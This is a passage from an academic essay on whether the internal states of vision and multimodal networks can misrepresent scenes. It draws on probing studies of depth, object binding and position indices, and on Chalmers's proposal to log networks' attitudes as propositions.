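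A single state can both describe and instruct. A command to raise the right arm makes the arm go up, but other motor systems also respond to it by tensing muscles in the legs and pelvis before any feedback arrives. The tensing keeps the body upright because the arm is about to rise. It would work equally well if the command had merely detected some other sign of the coming movement, so Shea concludes that the command also describes the arm as raised. The description and the instruction can also concern different conditions. A honeybee's dance describes where nectar is and instructs other bees to fly there. If the nectar has gone but the bees still fly to the spot, the description is false but the instruction is fulfilled.

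Suppose the probe decodes a large, near object on the left from an early state in Stable Diffusion. The interventions suggest that such states help determine where the object appears. If this is how the network draws a coherent scene, the state has directive content on Shea's account. If the object ends up on the right, the instruction was not carried out, but the state was not false. The median Dice of 0.69 would then measure how closely the pictures matched the researchers' altered instructions.

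The early state may also describe the picture to come, since a description can be about something that will be true only by the time the system responds to it. Later steps have to add shadows in the right places. If the process that draws a shadow relies on the early state as a sign of where the object will be, the state is like the command to raise an arm. Researchers could test this by changing the state while preventing the object from moving. A shadow that matched the position indicated by the changed state, and not the object's actual position, would suggest that the process had relied on a false description.

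Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this. They inserted a second object into the depth map that guides the intervention and gradually increased its depth. The object moved back in the picture, and in some pictures it also became blurred or smaller. They had already shrunk the distant object in the depth map to respect perspective, so the intervention itself may have made it smaller. The blur wasn't in the map, but it may simply be part of how the model draws distant objects. They edited these maps by hand and didn't score the results across the whole dataset.

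Training complicates the case for directive content. The network learns by denoising existing pictures, so a layout state helps in training only if it matches the layout already in the picture. Its content during training therefore seems to be descriptive. The network is never scored in training on a picture it has generated from pure noise, so the directive function would have to come from design. Shea counts design as a source of task functions, and the developers built the system to generate pictures by applying the network repeatedly.

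Shea's discussion of rats shows how one state could both describe and direct. A place cell that is active because of where the rat is describes the rat's location. Shea then supposes that the cell for the next location on a route also becomes active as a target, and that the rat moves to reduce the difference between its current location and the target. That cell would then have the content "move to this location". The same pattern of activations in Stable Diffusion could likewise describe the layout of a noisy photograph and direct the layout of a new picture.

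Shea reports a stricter condition from Price, under which a system has directive content only if it can bring about the outcome through different behaviours in different circumstances. We could test a generator for this by disturbing the latent halfway through generation and checking whether the network restores the original layout. Chen and colleagues found that intervening in more than the first few steps added little, which shows that the early layout persists, but not that the network would restore it if it were disturbed.

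### Is the early layout hidden from the output?

Chen and colleagues also ran TRACER and MiDaS on images decoded partway through generation. TRACER couldn't find the objects in the early images, and in one picture of a hotel room, MiDaS failed until step 11. But the probe was trained for the purpose, while TRACER and MiDaS were trained on clean pictures, and such a comparison can mislead. For example, at the last step, a linear probe on the autoencoder still had a depth error of 0.84, although MiDaS could obtain the whole depth map from the autoencoder's picture.

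Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, made a fairer comparison for models that generate human movement from text. At each step, a diffusion model provides an estimate of the finished sample. If *x<sub>t</sub>* is the noisy sample and *ε̂* is the predicted noise, the estimate is

*x̂*<sub>0</sub> = (*x<sub>t</sub>* − √(1 − *ᾱ<sub>t</sub>*) *ε̂*) / √*ᾱ<sub>t</sub>*,

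where *ᾱ<sub>t</sub>* is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller when there is more noise. Some models predict the finished sample directly. Ghorbani trained one readout on this estimate and another on the estimate together with a layer's activations, and tuned both with equal care.

A fifth of the way through generation, linear probes on one model's layers accounted for 84% of the variation in the balance of the final motion (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.84). But the estimate was about as informative. Adding a layer to it improved the score by at most 0.01, both for balance and for whether the body was off the ground. The clear exception was how fast a jumping body falls. The layers of one model added about 0.08 to that score early on, but less in later steps.

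These results concern motion, so they don't establish whether Stable Diffusion's own estimate shows the layout by step 5. But they are a reason to check the estimate before claiming that the layout is hidden. The finding that the activations contain the layout early would still hold either way.

Motion models also make it easier to distinguish accuracy about the model's output from accuracy about the real world, which are easy to confuse in pictures. Ghorbani calculated the labels directly from joint positions, without a second model. Between 9% and 18% of samples showed a body floating above the ground, and in one slow walk the estimate 20% of the way through generation already floated where the finished motion did. An early state that predicts this floating is accurate if it represents the motion to come, but wrong if it represents how a real person would walk.

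### Encoders tested on measured rooms

Image encoders that process photographs of real places can be wrong in a more familiar way, by misrepresenting those places. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) froze several networks and trained probes to predict the measured depths in NYUv2's indoor scenes. They saw no reason to expect networks to encode depth linearly, so they used a nonlinear probe that combined several layers. The probe divided the range from 0 to 10 metres into 256 bins, estimated a probability for each bin, and predicted the average of the bins' distances, weighted by these probabilities.

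They also tested photographs of single objects, rescaling each object's depth so that its nearest visible point was 0 and its farthest was 1.

| Network | Rooms: error in metres | Rooms: pixels within 25% | Objects: pixels within 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (base size) | 0.331 | 93.4% | 68.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.480 | 82.6% | 51.9% |
| MiDaS | 0.530 | 78.7% | 58.5% |
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden patches | 0.660 | 67.9% | 36.3% |
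| CLIP (base size) | 0.945 | 52.1% | 25.0% |

MiDaS, which supplied the depth labels for the 2023 study, did worse on rooms than Stable Diffusion. The 0.530-metre error came from a new probe on MiDaS's internal features, so it doesn't measure the error in those labels, which were MiDaS's own output. But it is a reason not to assume that a result is accurate because it agrees with MiDaS.

CLIP placed about half of the pixels within 25% of the right distance, but its depth maps were blurry. El Banani and colleagues describe CLIP and MAE as capturing rough regularities, such as floor pixels being close. A map of a typical room would be partly right about almost any room, so a moderate score is weak evidence that a state represents the particular room in the photograph. CLIP's errors were much more obvious for objects, which appear in more varied positions and so offer fewer regularities to rely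 on.

The choice of probe also affects these errors. With this probe, the larger version of DINOv2 had an error of 0.309 metres. Siméoni and colleagues measured the same error for DINOv3 with a linear probe, and in their study DINOv2 did clearly worse than DINOv3. The studies differ in other ways too, but changing the probe and procedure apparently made as much difference as a new generation of encoder.

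The correlation between DINOv2's errors in depth and its errors in surface slope was weak, at 0.37 across images and 0.13 across pixels. El Banani and colleagues think the two tasks rely on different visual cues. We might expect the errors to occur together if a single internal map produced both depths and slopes, but the weak correlation doesn't rule out such a map, because a map that places every surface a metre too far away can still have the right slopes.

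### What a score treats as an error

The "within 25%" score counts a pixel as right if

max(*d̂*/*d*, *d*/*d̂*) < 1.25,

where *d* is the true distance and *d̂* is the probe's reading. A door eight metres away may read as anything between 6.4 and 10 metres, while a cup one metre away has to fall between 0.8 and 1.25. Researchers often report looser versions with limits of 1.25<sup>2</sup> and 1.25<sup>3</sup>. A reading of five metres for the door is off by a factor of 1.6, so it fails the first two tests and passes the third.

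This score and the error in metres can rank two encoders in opposite orders, because the score compares ratios and the error compares differences. Suppose the readings from encoder P are 1.4 metres for the cup and 8 for the door, and those from encoder Q are 1 and 6.5. We can also score the readings on inverse depth, which is one divided by the distance, because MiDaS's output is proportional to it.

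| Score | Encoder P | Encoder Q |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in metres | 0.28 | 1.06 |
| Surfaces within 25% | One of two | Both |
| Root-mean-square error in inverse depth | 0.20 | 0.02 |

P is better in metres, and Q is better by the other two measures. An error of 0.1 in inverse depth turns one metre into 0.91 metres but can turn eight metres into 4.4. Anyone who scores a state by inverse depth therefore assumes that it represents near surfaces much more exactly than far ones. This assumption may suit reaching for a cup, but it wouldn't suit measuring corridors.

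The choice of measure can also affect comparisons between real models, although the differences may be small. In El Banani and colleagues' results for rooms, FCMAE, a convolutional relative of MAE, had more pixels within 25% of the true depth than a convolutional CLIP trained with extra image augmentation (82.7% against 82.1%), but its error in metres was larger (0.486 against 0.478).

For single objects, the rescaling from 0 to 1 removes both the distance to the object and its thickness. A cow and a toy cow photographed from matching angles could have the same correct map. El Banani and colleagues adopted this scale because probes trained to predict an object's depth in metres learned its average distance and missed its shape. The object scores therefore assess different content from the room scores, so DINOv2's fall from 93.4% on rooms to 68.8% on objects doesn't show that it represents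 objects less accurately.

Thresholds matter for orientation too. *ImageNet3D* (2024) tested linear probes for the direction an object faces and counted an answer as right if it was within 30 degrees of the true direction. An estimate 31 degrees off therefore counts the same as one that has the object facing backwards. DINOv2 scored highest on this measure, although the gaps between networks were much smaller than in an earlier study.

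### The same chair from another side

A depth map shows only the surfaces visible from one position. El Banani and colleagues also tested whether a network's activations for the same physical point stay similar when the camera moves. For each point in one photograph of an object, they found the point in another photograph with the closest activation vector. They kept the 1,000 most distinctive matches and counted how many were near the correct point on the object.

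When the camera angle differed by less than 30 degrees, 90.6% of the matches from DINOv2's last layers were right, as were 91.2% of those from an intermediate layer of Stable Diffusion. When it differed by 90 to 120 degrees, these figures fell to 32.0% and 11.1%. When Stable Diffusion made mistakes on chairs, it tended to match a leg with another leg, or a corner of the seat with another corner, apparently based on both the kind of part and its place in the picture. El Banani and colleagues conclude that the networks' representations are "view-consistent, not 3D consistent".

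Whether these networks misrepresent the chair depends on what we take the activations to represent. If a vector stands for one particular leg, matching it to a different leg reveals an error, but if it stands for "a chair leg on the right of the picture", both vectors may be correct. Peacocke's scenarios are centred on a viewpoint, and a correct scenario should change when the viewpoint does. A matching test therefore assumes that the activations identify points on the object, and a network can fail it without being wrong about how far away anything is.

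Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, found that measures of depth, matching and overall layout can disagree sharply. They trained a small transformer on a frozen network's features for four video frames to predict depth, camera position, and 3D points in the first frame's coordinates. Before measuring the error in the points, they shifted, rotated and rescaled the predicted points to best fit the true ones, so this score reflects the scene's shape and not its size or position.

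On a collection of large, cluttered scenes, DINOv2 had a lower depth error than V-JEPA, a self-supervised video encoder (0.534 against 0.613), but a much higher point error (2.814 against 1.576). DINOv2 was also good at matching points between views in a separate test on videos of single objects, though its point error on those videos was the highest of the seven networks. Huang and colleagues gave DINOv2 each frame separately, so its features couldn't place all the frames in a shared space, and the probe had to do that. It would be odd to call DINOv2's states mistaken about a layout they couldn't represent.

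Video generators did well in this study. WAN2.1-14B had a point error of 1.051 on the cluttered scenes, against 1.379 for Fast3R, a model trained specifically to reconstruct 3D scenes. Fast3R was slightly better on the videos of single objects, which came from a collection in its training data. Huang and colleagues got features from a generator by adding noise to a real video and running a single denoising step, so the generator's states could be right or wrong about a real place.

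The labels again came from another model, the 3D reconstruction system VGGT. VGGT received every frame, while the probe received only four, and Huang and colleagues considered VGGT's estimates more accurate than the annotations supplied with the videos. The places in the videos exist, so someone could in principle go back and measure them. When the researchers halved the width of the probe, WAN's point error rose by 25%, to 1.317, but the ranking of the four networks they retested stayed the same. Rankings from studies like this may therefore be more reliable than the error values.

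### Speed, direction and impossible events

A network that processes video may represent motion in the scene or motion across the picture. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, used generated videos of a single moving ball to probe two families of video encoder, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. The probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from early layers, but could reliably read the direction of motion only from about a third of the way through the network.

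They measured motion in pixels per frame. A ball two metres away moving across the view at one metre per second covers as many pixels per frame as a ball four metres away moving at two. A state that assigns both balls the same value is right about their motion across the picture, but if that value represents speed in metres per second, it is wrong about at least one of them. A probe that successfully predicts pixels per frame can't show which of these the state represents unless the videos vary the distance to the ball.

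The position where a probe reads a state can also mislead us about what the state represents. Once the ball's direction became readable, Joseph and colleagues could recover it from many patches of the video, including patches that didn't show the ball. If we read the grid of patches as a map, the activation at a patch of empty floor would seem to represent, falsely, that something there was moving to the right. It makes more sense to take the activation to represent the ball's motion, wherever in the grid the activation occurs.

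The encoders could also distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as a cube turning into a cone. The accuracy of linear probes on V-JEPA 2 rose from near chance to roughly 85–95% at about the same depth where direction became readable. But the activation patterns for the two tasks were nearly unrelated, so the encoder could be wrong about a ball's direction and still right that the event was impossible.

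Scores on a different test of intuitive physics depended heavily on the type of probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that networks in the V-JEPA family scored roughly 43% to 48% on pairs of videos with linear probes, 72% to 88% with small nonlinear probes, and above 93% with probes that could compare moments in time. A probe that compares moments may itself be detecting that an object has vanished. If so, the encoder may have represented where the object was at each moment, perhaps quite accurately, without representing that anything impossible had happened.

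## Do vision and multimodal models combine contents as a sentence does?

A grid of distances can be accurate at every point without representing that the door and the chair are two things, or that the chair is the red one. A sentence can express these facts because of how its parts combine. For Williams and colleagues, it is a separate research question how a network's simple vehicles, such as those for objects and properties, combine into complex vehicles that represent facts. For vision, most of the evidence concerns binding, the joining of a property to the object that has it.

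### What a sentence does with its parts

Besides having separable parts with distinct roles, a sentence lets those parts recombine, so the words of "the red square is left of the blue circle" can describe a blue square and a red circle instead. A speaker can also apply general operations to the whole sentence, such as denying it. Each of these features suggests a test for a network:

| Requirement | What a test could look for |
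|---|---|
| Separable parts | An intervention changes the colour a state represents but not the shape |
| Distinct roles | The state differs between "square left of circle" and "circle left of square" |
| Recombination | The network copes with a colour and a shape it never met together in training |
| General operations | "Not" works with a property that training never paired with "not" |

The parts of a representation don't alone determine how a network uses them. *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of computation. A content-specific step reliably leads to true outputs only because of the particular contents of its input and output. For example, an image classifier may go from certain patterns of pixels to the label "train", but this doesn't show which patterns should lead to "cherry". A non-content-specific step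 works the same way whatever the contents are. We can infer "Abe flies" from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow", and the same inference works for robins.

Content-specific steps can take structured representations as input. Someone may go directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" without using a general rule of inference. Conversely, some networks compare a new situation with each stored memory by the same measure of similarity, and Shea counts this as non-content-specific even if the memories have no recombinable parts. For negation, a network might learn to associate "not open" with pictures of closed doors, but this content-specific association wouldn't help with "not red".

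At a low level, every layer of a network multiplies and adds numbers in the same way for any picture. Shea instead applies the distinction between content-specific and more general steps to distributed patterns of activation, where the representations are. He thinks the steps between layers in an image classifier are often content-specific, but that training could also produce more general ones. For instance, some parts of language models seem to specialise in the object of a sentence, whatever words it contains.

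### Red square, blue circle

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, illustrate the binding problem with two pictures. One contains a red square and a blue circle, and the other a blue square and a red circle. Suppose a network has a single list of active features for each picture. Both lists contain "red", "blue", "square" and "circle". If the network adds up a vector for each feature,

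*v* = *v*<sub>red</sub> + *v*<sub>square</sub> + *v*<sub>blue</sub> + *v*<sub>circle</sub>,

the total is the same for both pictures, so no probe could tell them apart. A list of sparse autoencoder features has the same limitation if it leaves out where each feature was active.

Such a state would still be wrong if, for example, "green" were active when nothing in the picture is green. But it can't be wrong about which object is red, because its content fits both arrangements equally well.

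A network could avoid the problem with a feature for every combination, such as "red square". With ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures, this takes 1,000 features instead of 30, and "red" is no longer a separate part of any of them. The network could also use location. If "red" and "square" are active at one image patch and "blue" and "circle" at another, the grid of patches distinguishes this picture from one of a blue square and a red circle.

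In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) tested what happens to this information when a readout combines the patches. They froze the image encoder SigLIP and showed it scenes with one small target among 10 to 50 other objects. The target was a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, and the task was to name its colour and shape. Every scene also contained objects that shared the target's colour or shape, but only the target combined one of those three colours with one of those two shapes.

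The researchers then edited the scenes so that the target swapped colour, shape or both with another object. The overall counts of colours and shapes stayed the same, so a list of features would hardly change. A readout counted as correct only if it was right about both the original and the edited scene, which would happen by chance 1/36 of the time (2.8%).

| Readout of the same frozen encoder | Both scenes right |
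|---|---|
| SigLIP's own summary vector | 3.2% |
| Average of all patch vectors | 3.5% |
| Learned weighted average that can favour some patches | 93.5% |
| Average of only the target's patches | 99.3% |

All four were at least 99.6% accurate when the target appeared alone, so the difficulty came from the other objects. Averaging makes a small change very hard to detect. If an edit affects four of SigLIP's 729 patch vectors, the average moves by only 4/729, or about 0.5%, of the mean change at those four patches. When two objects swap colours, their changes may also largely cancel. The readouts that pooled the whole picture seem to have relied on counting. Adding objects with the target's shape raised the accuracy of the plain average, while adding objects with the other possible target shape lowered it.

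The 93.5% shows that the information was still in the patch vectors, but not that they contain anything like a subject and a predicate. The learned readout could find the target by giving one point for a target colour and one for a target shape, so that the target would score two and everything else at most one. This would work whether each patch had its own short list of features or a feature for each combination. Researchers could find out which by leaving "purple triangle" out of the readout's training and then testing whether the readout could name one.

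The gap was smaller in photographs. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked pairs of questions, such as "What color is the above animal?" and "What color is the below animal?", about two animals of different colours. With ten possible answers, random guessing would get both right 1% of the time, and a readout given only the questions got both right 2.3% of the time. Adding a vector for the whole picture raised this to about 4%. A readout that used the question to select patches reached 17.0%, and one given the correct region reached 33.0%. They attribute much of the remaining error to unreliable colour labels and to objects with several colours.

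### Which patches belong together?

Most objects cover many patches, so a grid with a short list of features at each place still doesn't represent which patches belong to one thing. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to answer that question for pairs of patches. Their best probe projects the patch vectors *x* and *y* into a small space and compares them there:

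*p*(same object) = σ(*x*<sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>2</sub>*y* + *b*),

where σ turns the score into a probability, and *W*<sub>1</sub>, *W*<sub>2</sub> and *b* are learned. For the large version of DINOv2, the probe was right about 90.2% of pairs. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, because most pairs come from different objects. The best scores were 82.9% for CLIP and only 76.3% for MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches. All these networks are transformers, so the ability seems to depend on the training objective.

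The probe did better than one that first assigned each patch to a class, such as "car", and then compared the classes. This suggests the vectors carry some information about individual objects. But in a test picture with two identical red cars, a different red car and a red boat, only the middle layers distinguished the cars from one another. Later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together.

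Li and colleagues also altered the part of each vector that the probe used. When they shuffled this part among patches, the score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and DINOv2's own training loss rose. When they used the true outlines to make this part more similar across patches of the same object, the score rose to as much as 37.0%. These results suggest that the information is usable. But the researchers retrained the outlining component each time, and they say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

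The 90.2% also hides a pattern. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answer changes with the distance *d* between two patches of the same object, and found that it roughly follows

*P*(same | *d*) = *a*e<sup>−*d*/λ</sup> + *c*.

The probability falls with distance and levels off at *c*. In DINOv3, for objects covering at least 64 patches, it was 0.74 for patches less than three apart, 0.60 for those six to ten apart, and 0.52 for those 15 to 22 apart. It fell with all three types of probe, though by different amounts. CLIP showed a similar pattern.

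Two patches of an image either belong to the same object or they don't. If a dog's nose and middle belong to the same object, and so do its middle and tail, then its nose and tail must too. Suppose these three patches lie in a line, each eight patches from the next, and we count a pair as bound when the probability is at least 0.55. On Singal's figures, the nose would typically be bound to the middle and the middle to the tail, but not the nose to the tail, whereas the parts of a sentence's grammatical subject all belong to the same subject.

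The probe also did worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, by 12 to 13 percentage points at the layers where the gap was largest. Simple similarity between the patch vectors accounted for at most about half of that gap. When the state groups patches from two cars, it is wrong if it represents that the patches belong to one object, but right if it represents that they belong to the same kind of object.

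Even perfect grouping would not provide distinct roles. Li and colleagues built their probes to give the same answer for *x* and *y* as for *y* and *x*, which suits "same object" but not "left of" or "chases". Singal found that a patch on a part, such as a mug's handle, was grouped with the mug as strongly as two patches of the mug were with each other. A sentence can express that the handle is part of the mug and not the reverse.

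### An index that links words, and one that links places

Language models also have to keep track of what belongs to what. If a text states that Alice lives in Shanghai and Bob lives in Paris, the four names alone don't show who lives where. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models add a vector to each name's activation that works like a tag shared by the names that belong together. Li and colleagues describe these tags, called binding IDs, as a low-dimensional code that researchers can edit to change a relation, for example to make the model link Alice to Paris.

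Feng, Steinhardt and Stuart Russell then developed propositional probes (2024). Such a probe decodes a person from one activation and a city from another, then matches them using a binding subspace, which is a set of directions along which the activations for bound words are similar. If "Alice" is closer to "Shanghai" than to "Paris" in that subspace, the probe returns the proposition that Alice lives in Shanghai. The proposition can be false even if the probe decodes every name correctly, because the model may have linked the wrong pair. The researchers choose the possible relations in advance, though, so they partly supply the output's sentence-like form.

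Assouel and colleagues looked for similar indices in Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model. They showed the model several coloured shapes and had it complete a caption that already described all but one of them. At the last word of the partial caption, the model's middle layers separated cases by the position of the undescribed object, and later layers separated them by its colour and shape. The model apparently computed the object's position first, then used it to retrieve the colour and shape.

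To test this, they intervened on the keys of the image patches. In a transformer, a key is a vector that helps determine how much other parts of the network take from a patch. They averaged the difference between the keys at positions A and B over many images,

*D*<sub>A→B</sub> = average of (*k*<sub>B</sub> − *k*<sub>A</sub>),

then added *D* to the keys at A and subtracted it from those at B. Suppose the first number in a key encodes position and the second encodes colour, and that a red object at A has the key (1, 2) while a blue one at B has (4, 5). If both colours are equally common at both positions, the colour differences average out and *D* is (3, 0). The intervention changes the red object's key to (4, 2) and the blue object's to (1, 5). A later step that looks for position 1 will now find the blue object.

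When they did this in the layers that retrieve features, the model gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the positions. This is good evidence that position and colour are separable in the model. It also suggests that retrieval is not content-specific with respect to colour, since the same value of *D* worked for objects of different colours.

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found a similar sequence in five models, including the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. In one experiment, a picture showed three squares, and the correct answer was the colour of the first, red. They replaced the activation at the last word with one from a different picture, where the correct answer was the colour of the third square, black. In a few of Qwen2-VL-7B's layers, this made the model answer "blue", the colour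 of the third square in the original picture. The inserted activation therefore carried the position "third" but not the colour black. In later layers, the same replacement made the model answer "black".

They traced most of this information about order to the image encoder, and less to the language model. Probes trained only on patches that showed objects also gave consistent answers on background patches, in strips lined up with the objects. Strengthening the encoder's order information across the whole picture corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers about photographs.

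*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) seems to conflict with that finding. In the LLaVA and InternVL models it examined, probes could read a patch's row and column from the early layers of the image encoder but barely from its last layers. Probes could read the position again inside the language model. The two studies used different models and probed for different information. An encoder might lose a patch's exact coordinates and still preserve which of three objects comes first.

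Indices can also fail. Assouel and colleagues compared pictures in which many objects shared a colour or shape with pictures in which the objects were more distinct. They then replaced the activation at the last word with an average from the distinct pictures that had the same target position:

| Grid of objects | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, position replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
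| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

This resembles Harding's test for misrepresentation, although the original state may have represented the wrong position, or represented the right one too weakly. It isn't clear why shared features make the positions harder to represent, since a fully content-independent index shouldn't depend on whether two objects are both red. But the model has to match the objects already in the caption to places in the picture before it can work out which object is missing from the caption, and this matching does depend on the objects' features.

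### Word order and "not"

A model like CLIP compares one vector for a picture with one for a caption, so the binding problem can arise in either vector. The captions "a dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog" contain the same words. If the text encoder just added up a vector for each word, both captions would get the same vector, and so the same score with every picture.

A strict test uses two pictures and two such captions. The encoder passes only if it scores both correct pairings higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass one time in six, or about 17% of the time. Choosing between two captions for a single picture has a chance level of 50%, and an encoder could do better than that without using the picture if the correct caption sounded more usual.

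Michalkiewicz and colleagues cite studies from 2022 onwards in which models that compare whole pictures with whole captions struggled with word order, binding and spatial relations. They also cite a 2025 analysis by Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, who concluded that CLIP behaves like a bag of words across modalities but not within one. So a picture's vector may contain information about which object is red, even though the comparison with captions doesn't use it. By Harding's criteria, that information would not yet count as a representation for the task of matching captions.

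Negation is harder to learn from captions, because people rarely describe what a picture lacks. A text encoder that ignored "no" would favour pictures with dogs for the caption "a street with no dogs". Training would discourage this only if such pictures were in the same batch as the right one. The encoder might also learn that "no clouds" goes with a blue sky and "no hair" with a bald head. These associations would often give the right answer, but each applies only to a particular phrase. To show that an encoder has a general operation of negation, researchers would have to test it on nouns it had seen in training but never after "no".

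The experiments on patches and position indices don't test negation. A vision-language model could also correctly answer a question containing "not" without representing negation in its visual states. Its visual states might represent a dog in the picture, while the language model processes the word "not". The negation would then be a sentence-like operation on visual content, but it would happen outside the visual states.

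### A partial sentence or a labelled map?

The results on position can support the view that some models have part of a sentence's structure, because position and colour are separable and the same retrieval step works for different colours. Shea illustrates a related property, role-filler independence, with a family tree, in which a line between two portraits can represent that one person is the other's parent, whoever they are. A position index could work similarly for visual features, since "third from the left" can apply to an object of any colour or shape.

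But a map also separates places from what is at them. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) argues informally that any vision-language model that encodes the positions of its patches will develop indices for places that don't depend on the object. The argument assumes that a patch's activation has one part for content and another for position. If the argument is right, finding such an index is only weak evidence of sentence-like structure, because a grid with labelled places would have one too. The distinct roles in these experiments are also spatial. A model can work out that the square is left of the circle by comparing their positions, but comparing positions wouldn't be enough to represent who is chasing whom.

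At present, the map explains the visual results with fewer assumptions. Researchers could separate the two explanations with a video in which a red square and a blue square trade places while both turn grey. If the model can then identify the square that was red, it has an index that follows the object. If it chooses the square now in the red one's starting place, its index probably stands for the place.

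On either explanation, a state can be wrong about which object is red, but the error would be different. A labelled map is wrong if it has "red" at the wrong place. Suppose a transparent square and a transparent circle overlap exactly at one patch, and one is red and the other blue. A map with all four labels at that patch would be correct whichever shape was red. Only a state that joined "red" to "square" in some way other than by place could be wrong about which shape was red.

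## Where does restating a representation as a proposition fail?

People usually need sentences to explain what a vision network did, even if its states work more like maps than sentences. One way to explain a state is to write down the proposition it represents and check whether that proposition is true. The proposition often leaves out detail, but people can still use it to judge the state correctly. Sometimes, though, it makes a correct state look wrong or hides an error.

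### A log of judgments and goals

Chalmers wants researchers to pursue propositional interpretability, which means explaining AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. These are relations a system has to a proposition, such as believing it or wanting it to be true. The central challenge, which he calls thought logging, is to build a second system that takes facts about a network's computations and lists the network's attitudes over time. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgment with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A log for a robot with a camera might contain the judgment that a door is five metres ahead, the goal of stopping at the door, and the action of braking.

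A log like this distinguishes a network that judges the path to be clear from one that has the goal of clearing it. Chalmers accepts that we could in principle predict everything a network does from its algorithm alone. But he argues that an explanation based only on the algorithm would be hard to understand, leave out why the network acted, and miss generalisations. For example, two robots with different architectures might both brake because they judge a door to be near, and a list of their weights wouldn't show what they have in common.

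Chalmers's proposal doesn't require sentences inside the network. He counts map-like and picture-like states as "generalized propositional attitudes", so the fact that a grid of distances has no subject or predicate isn't enough to refute him. He also considers how to log perception, whose contents may go beyond language. The log might need special tools to convey these contents to the interpreter, or it might specify them less fully, for instance in mathematical terms.

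For a depth map, the mathematical option is fairly easy to develop. We can log the list of readings *x* together with a set *G* of the transformations that make no difference to the content. The state is then correct if the true distances *m* satisfy

*m* = *g*(*x*) for some *g* in *G*.

In the earlier example, reading A doubled the distances to four surfaces. If *G* contains only the transformation that leaves every number unchanged, the content is distance in metres and reading A is wrong. Reading A is right if *G* contains multiplication by any positive number, which makes the content the ratios between distances, or every increasing function, which makes it their order. This notation captures everything the state represents if we have chosen *G* correctly. Most of the failures below arise when we replace the notation with ordinary sentences.

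### When is lost detail harmless?

Suppose a state represents a door as between seven and nine metres away. The sentence "the door is more than three metres away" follows from the state's content but leaves out most of it. The state must be wrong if the sentence is false, but it can also be wrong when the sentence is true, for example if the door is 20 metres away.

The sentence "the door is exactly eight metres away" is more precise, but it doesn't follow from the content. If the door is at 8.5 metres, the sentence is false even though the state is correct. So a vague sentence can be a safer restatement than a precise one, but its truth doesn't prove that the whole state is correct.

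### Half a million true sentences

A grid of 32 by 32 patches gives 1,024 distances. If no two are equal, the grid supports 523,776 sentences of the form "this surface is nearer than that one", one for each pair of patches. There is also no limit to the number of sentences like "this surface is more than two metres away", because any distance can replace two metres. Nothing in the grid makes one of these sentences a better restatement of it than the others.

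Chalmers recognises a similar problem for beliefs. Anyone who believes *p* arguably has a standing disposition to believe "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so a complete log could be infinite. He suggests logging only attitudes that are active at the time, only the most significant ones, or only those that meet a search criterion.

Logging only what is active doesn't by itself shorten the list, because the whole grid is active at once. We could include a comparison only if later layers use it, which researchers can test with interventions. Searching also works well, because a researcher can calculate from the grid whether the door is behind the chair. In one respect, a depth map is easier to log than a set of beliefs. Chalmers points out that standard probing needs a separate probe for each proposition, so it won't find propositions that no one anticipated. A dense depth probe recovers the distance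 at every patch, including patches no one thought to ask about.

All these sentences follow from the map, but counting the true ones can be very misleading. Suppose the grid represents distances in metres and doubles every one. It is then wrong at all 1,024 patches, so a log of the distances alone would be 0% true. Adding the 523,776 comparisons, which are all still true, would raise that to 99.8%. The score depends on which sentences the interpreter includes, so it can't replace a measure of how much the map differs from the scene.

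### Confidence is not accuracy

A log that records only whether each sentence is true or false also leaves out the size of an error. If a door is eight metres away, "five metres" and "7.9 metres" are both recorded as false. This omission matters unless we only want to know whether a state is exactly right.

Chalmers's logs can include credences, which also come in degrees, but credences measure the network's confidence, not the size of its error. A network could be certain of an estimate of 7.9 metres that is almost right, or doubt an estimate of five metres that is far off. The log has to contain the distance itself for us to recover the size of the error.

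Credences do help when a probe reports an average of possible distances, weighted by their probabilities, as El Banani and colleagues' depth probe did. Suppose such a probe is run on a photo of a wall with a corridor painted on it. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to two metres, where the wall is, and 0.5 to eight metres, where the painted door appears to be. The average is five metres, but if we log "the surface is five metres away", the entry is wrong about both the wall and the painted scene, and the probe gave that distance no probability. An entry with both credences would show that the reading was divided between two distances, one of which was right. However, the probabilities come from the probe, so we would still need evidence that the network's own state is divided in the same way.

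### Sentences that can't change alone

Suppose a grid puts a chair at three metres, a lamp at five and a door at eight. We might log three sentences:

- The chair is nearer than the lamp.
- The lamp is nearer than the door.
- The chair is nearer than the door.

The third sentence follows from the other two, so no intervention on the distances can make it alone false. Reversing the order of the chair and the door also changes where at least one of them is relative to the lamp. So the third sentence doesn't correspond to a part of the grid that researchers could remove or replace separately.

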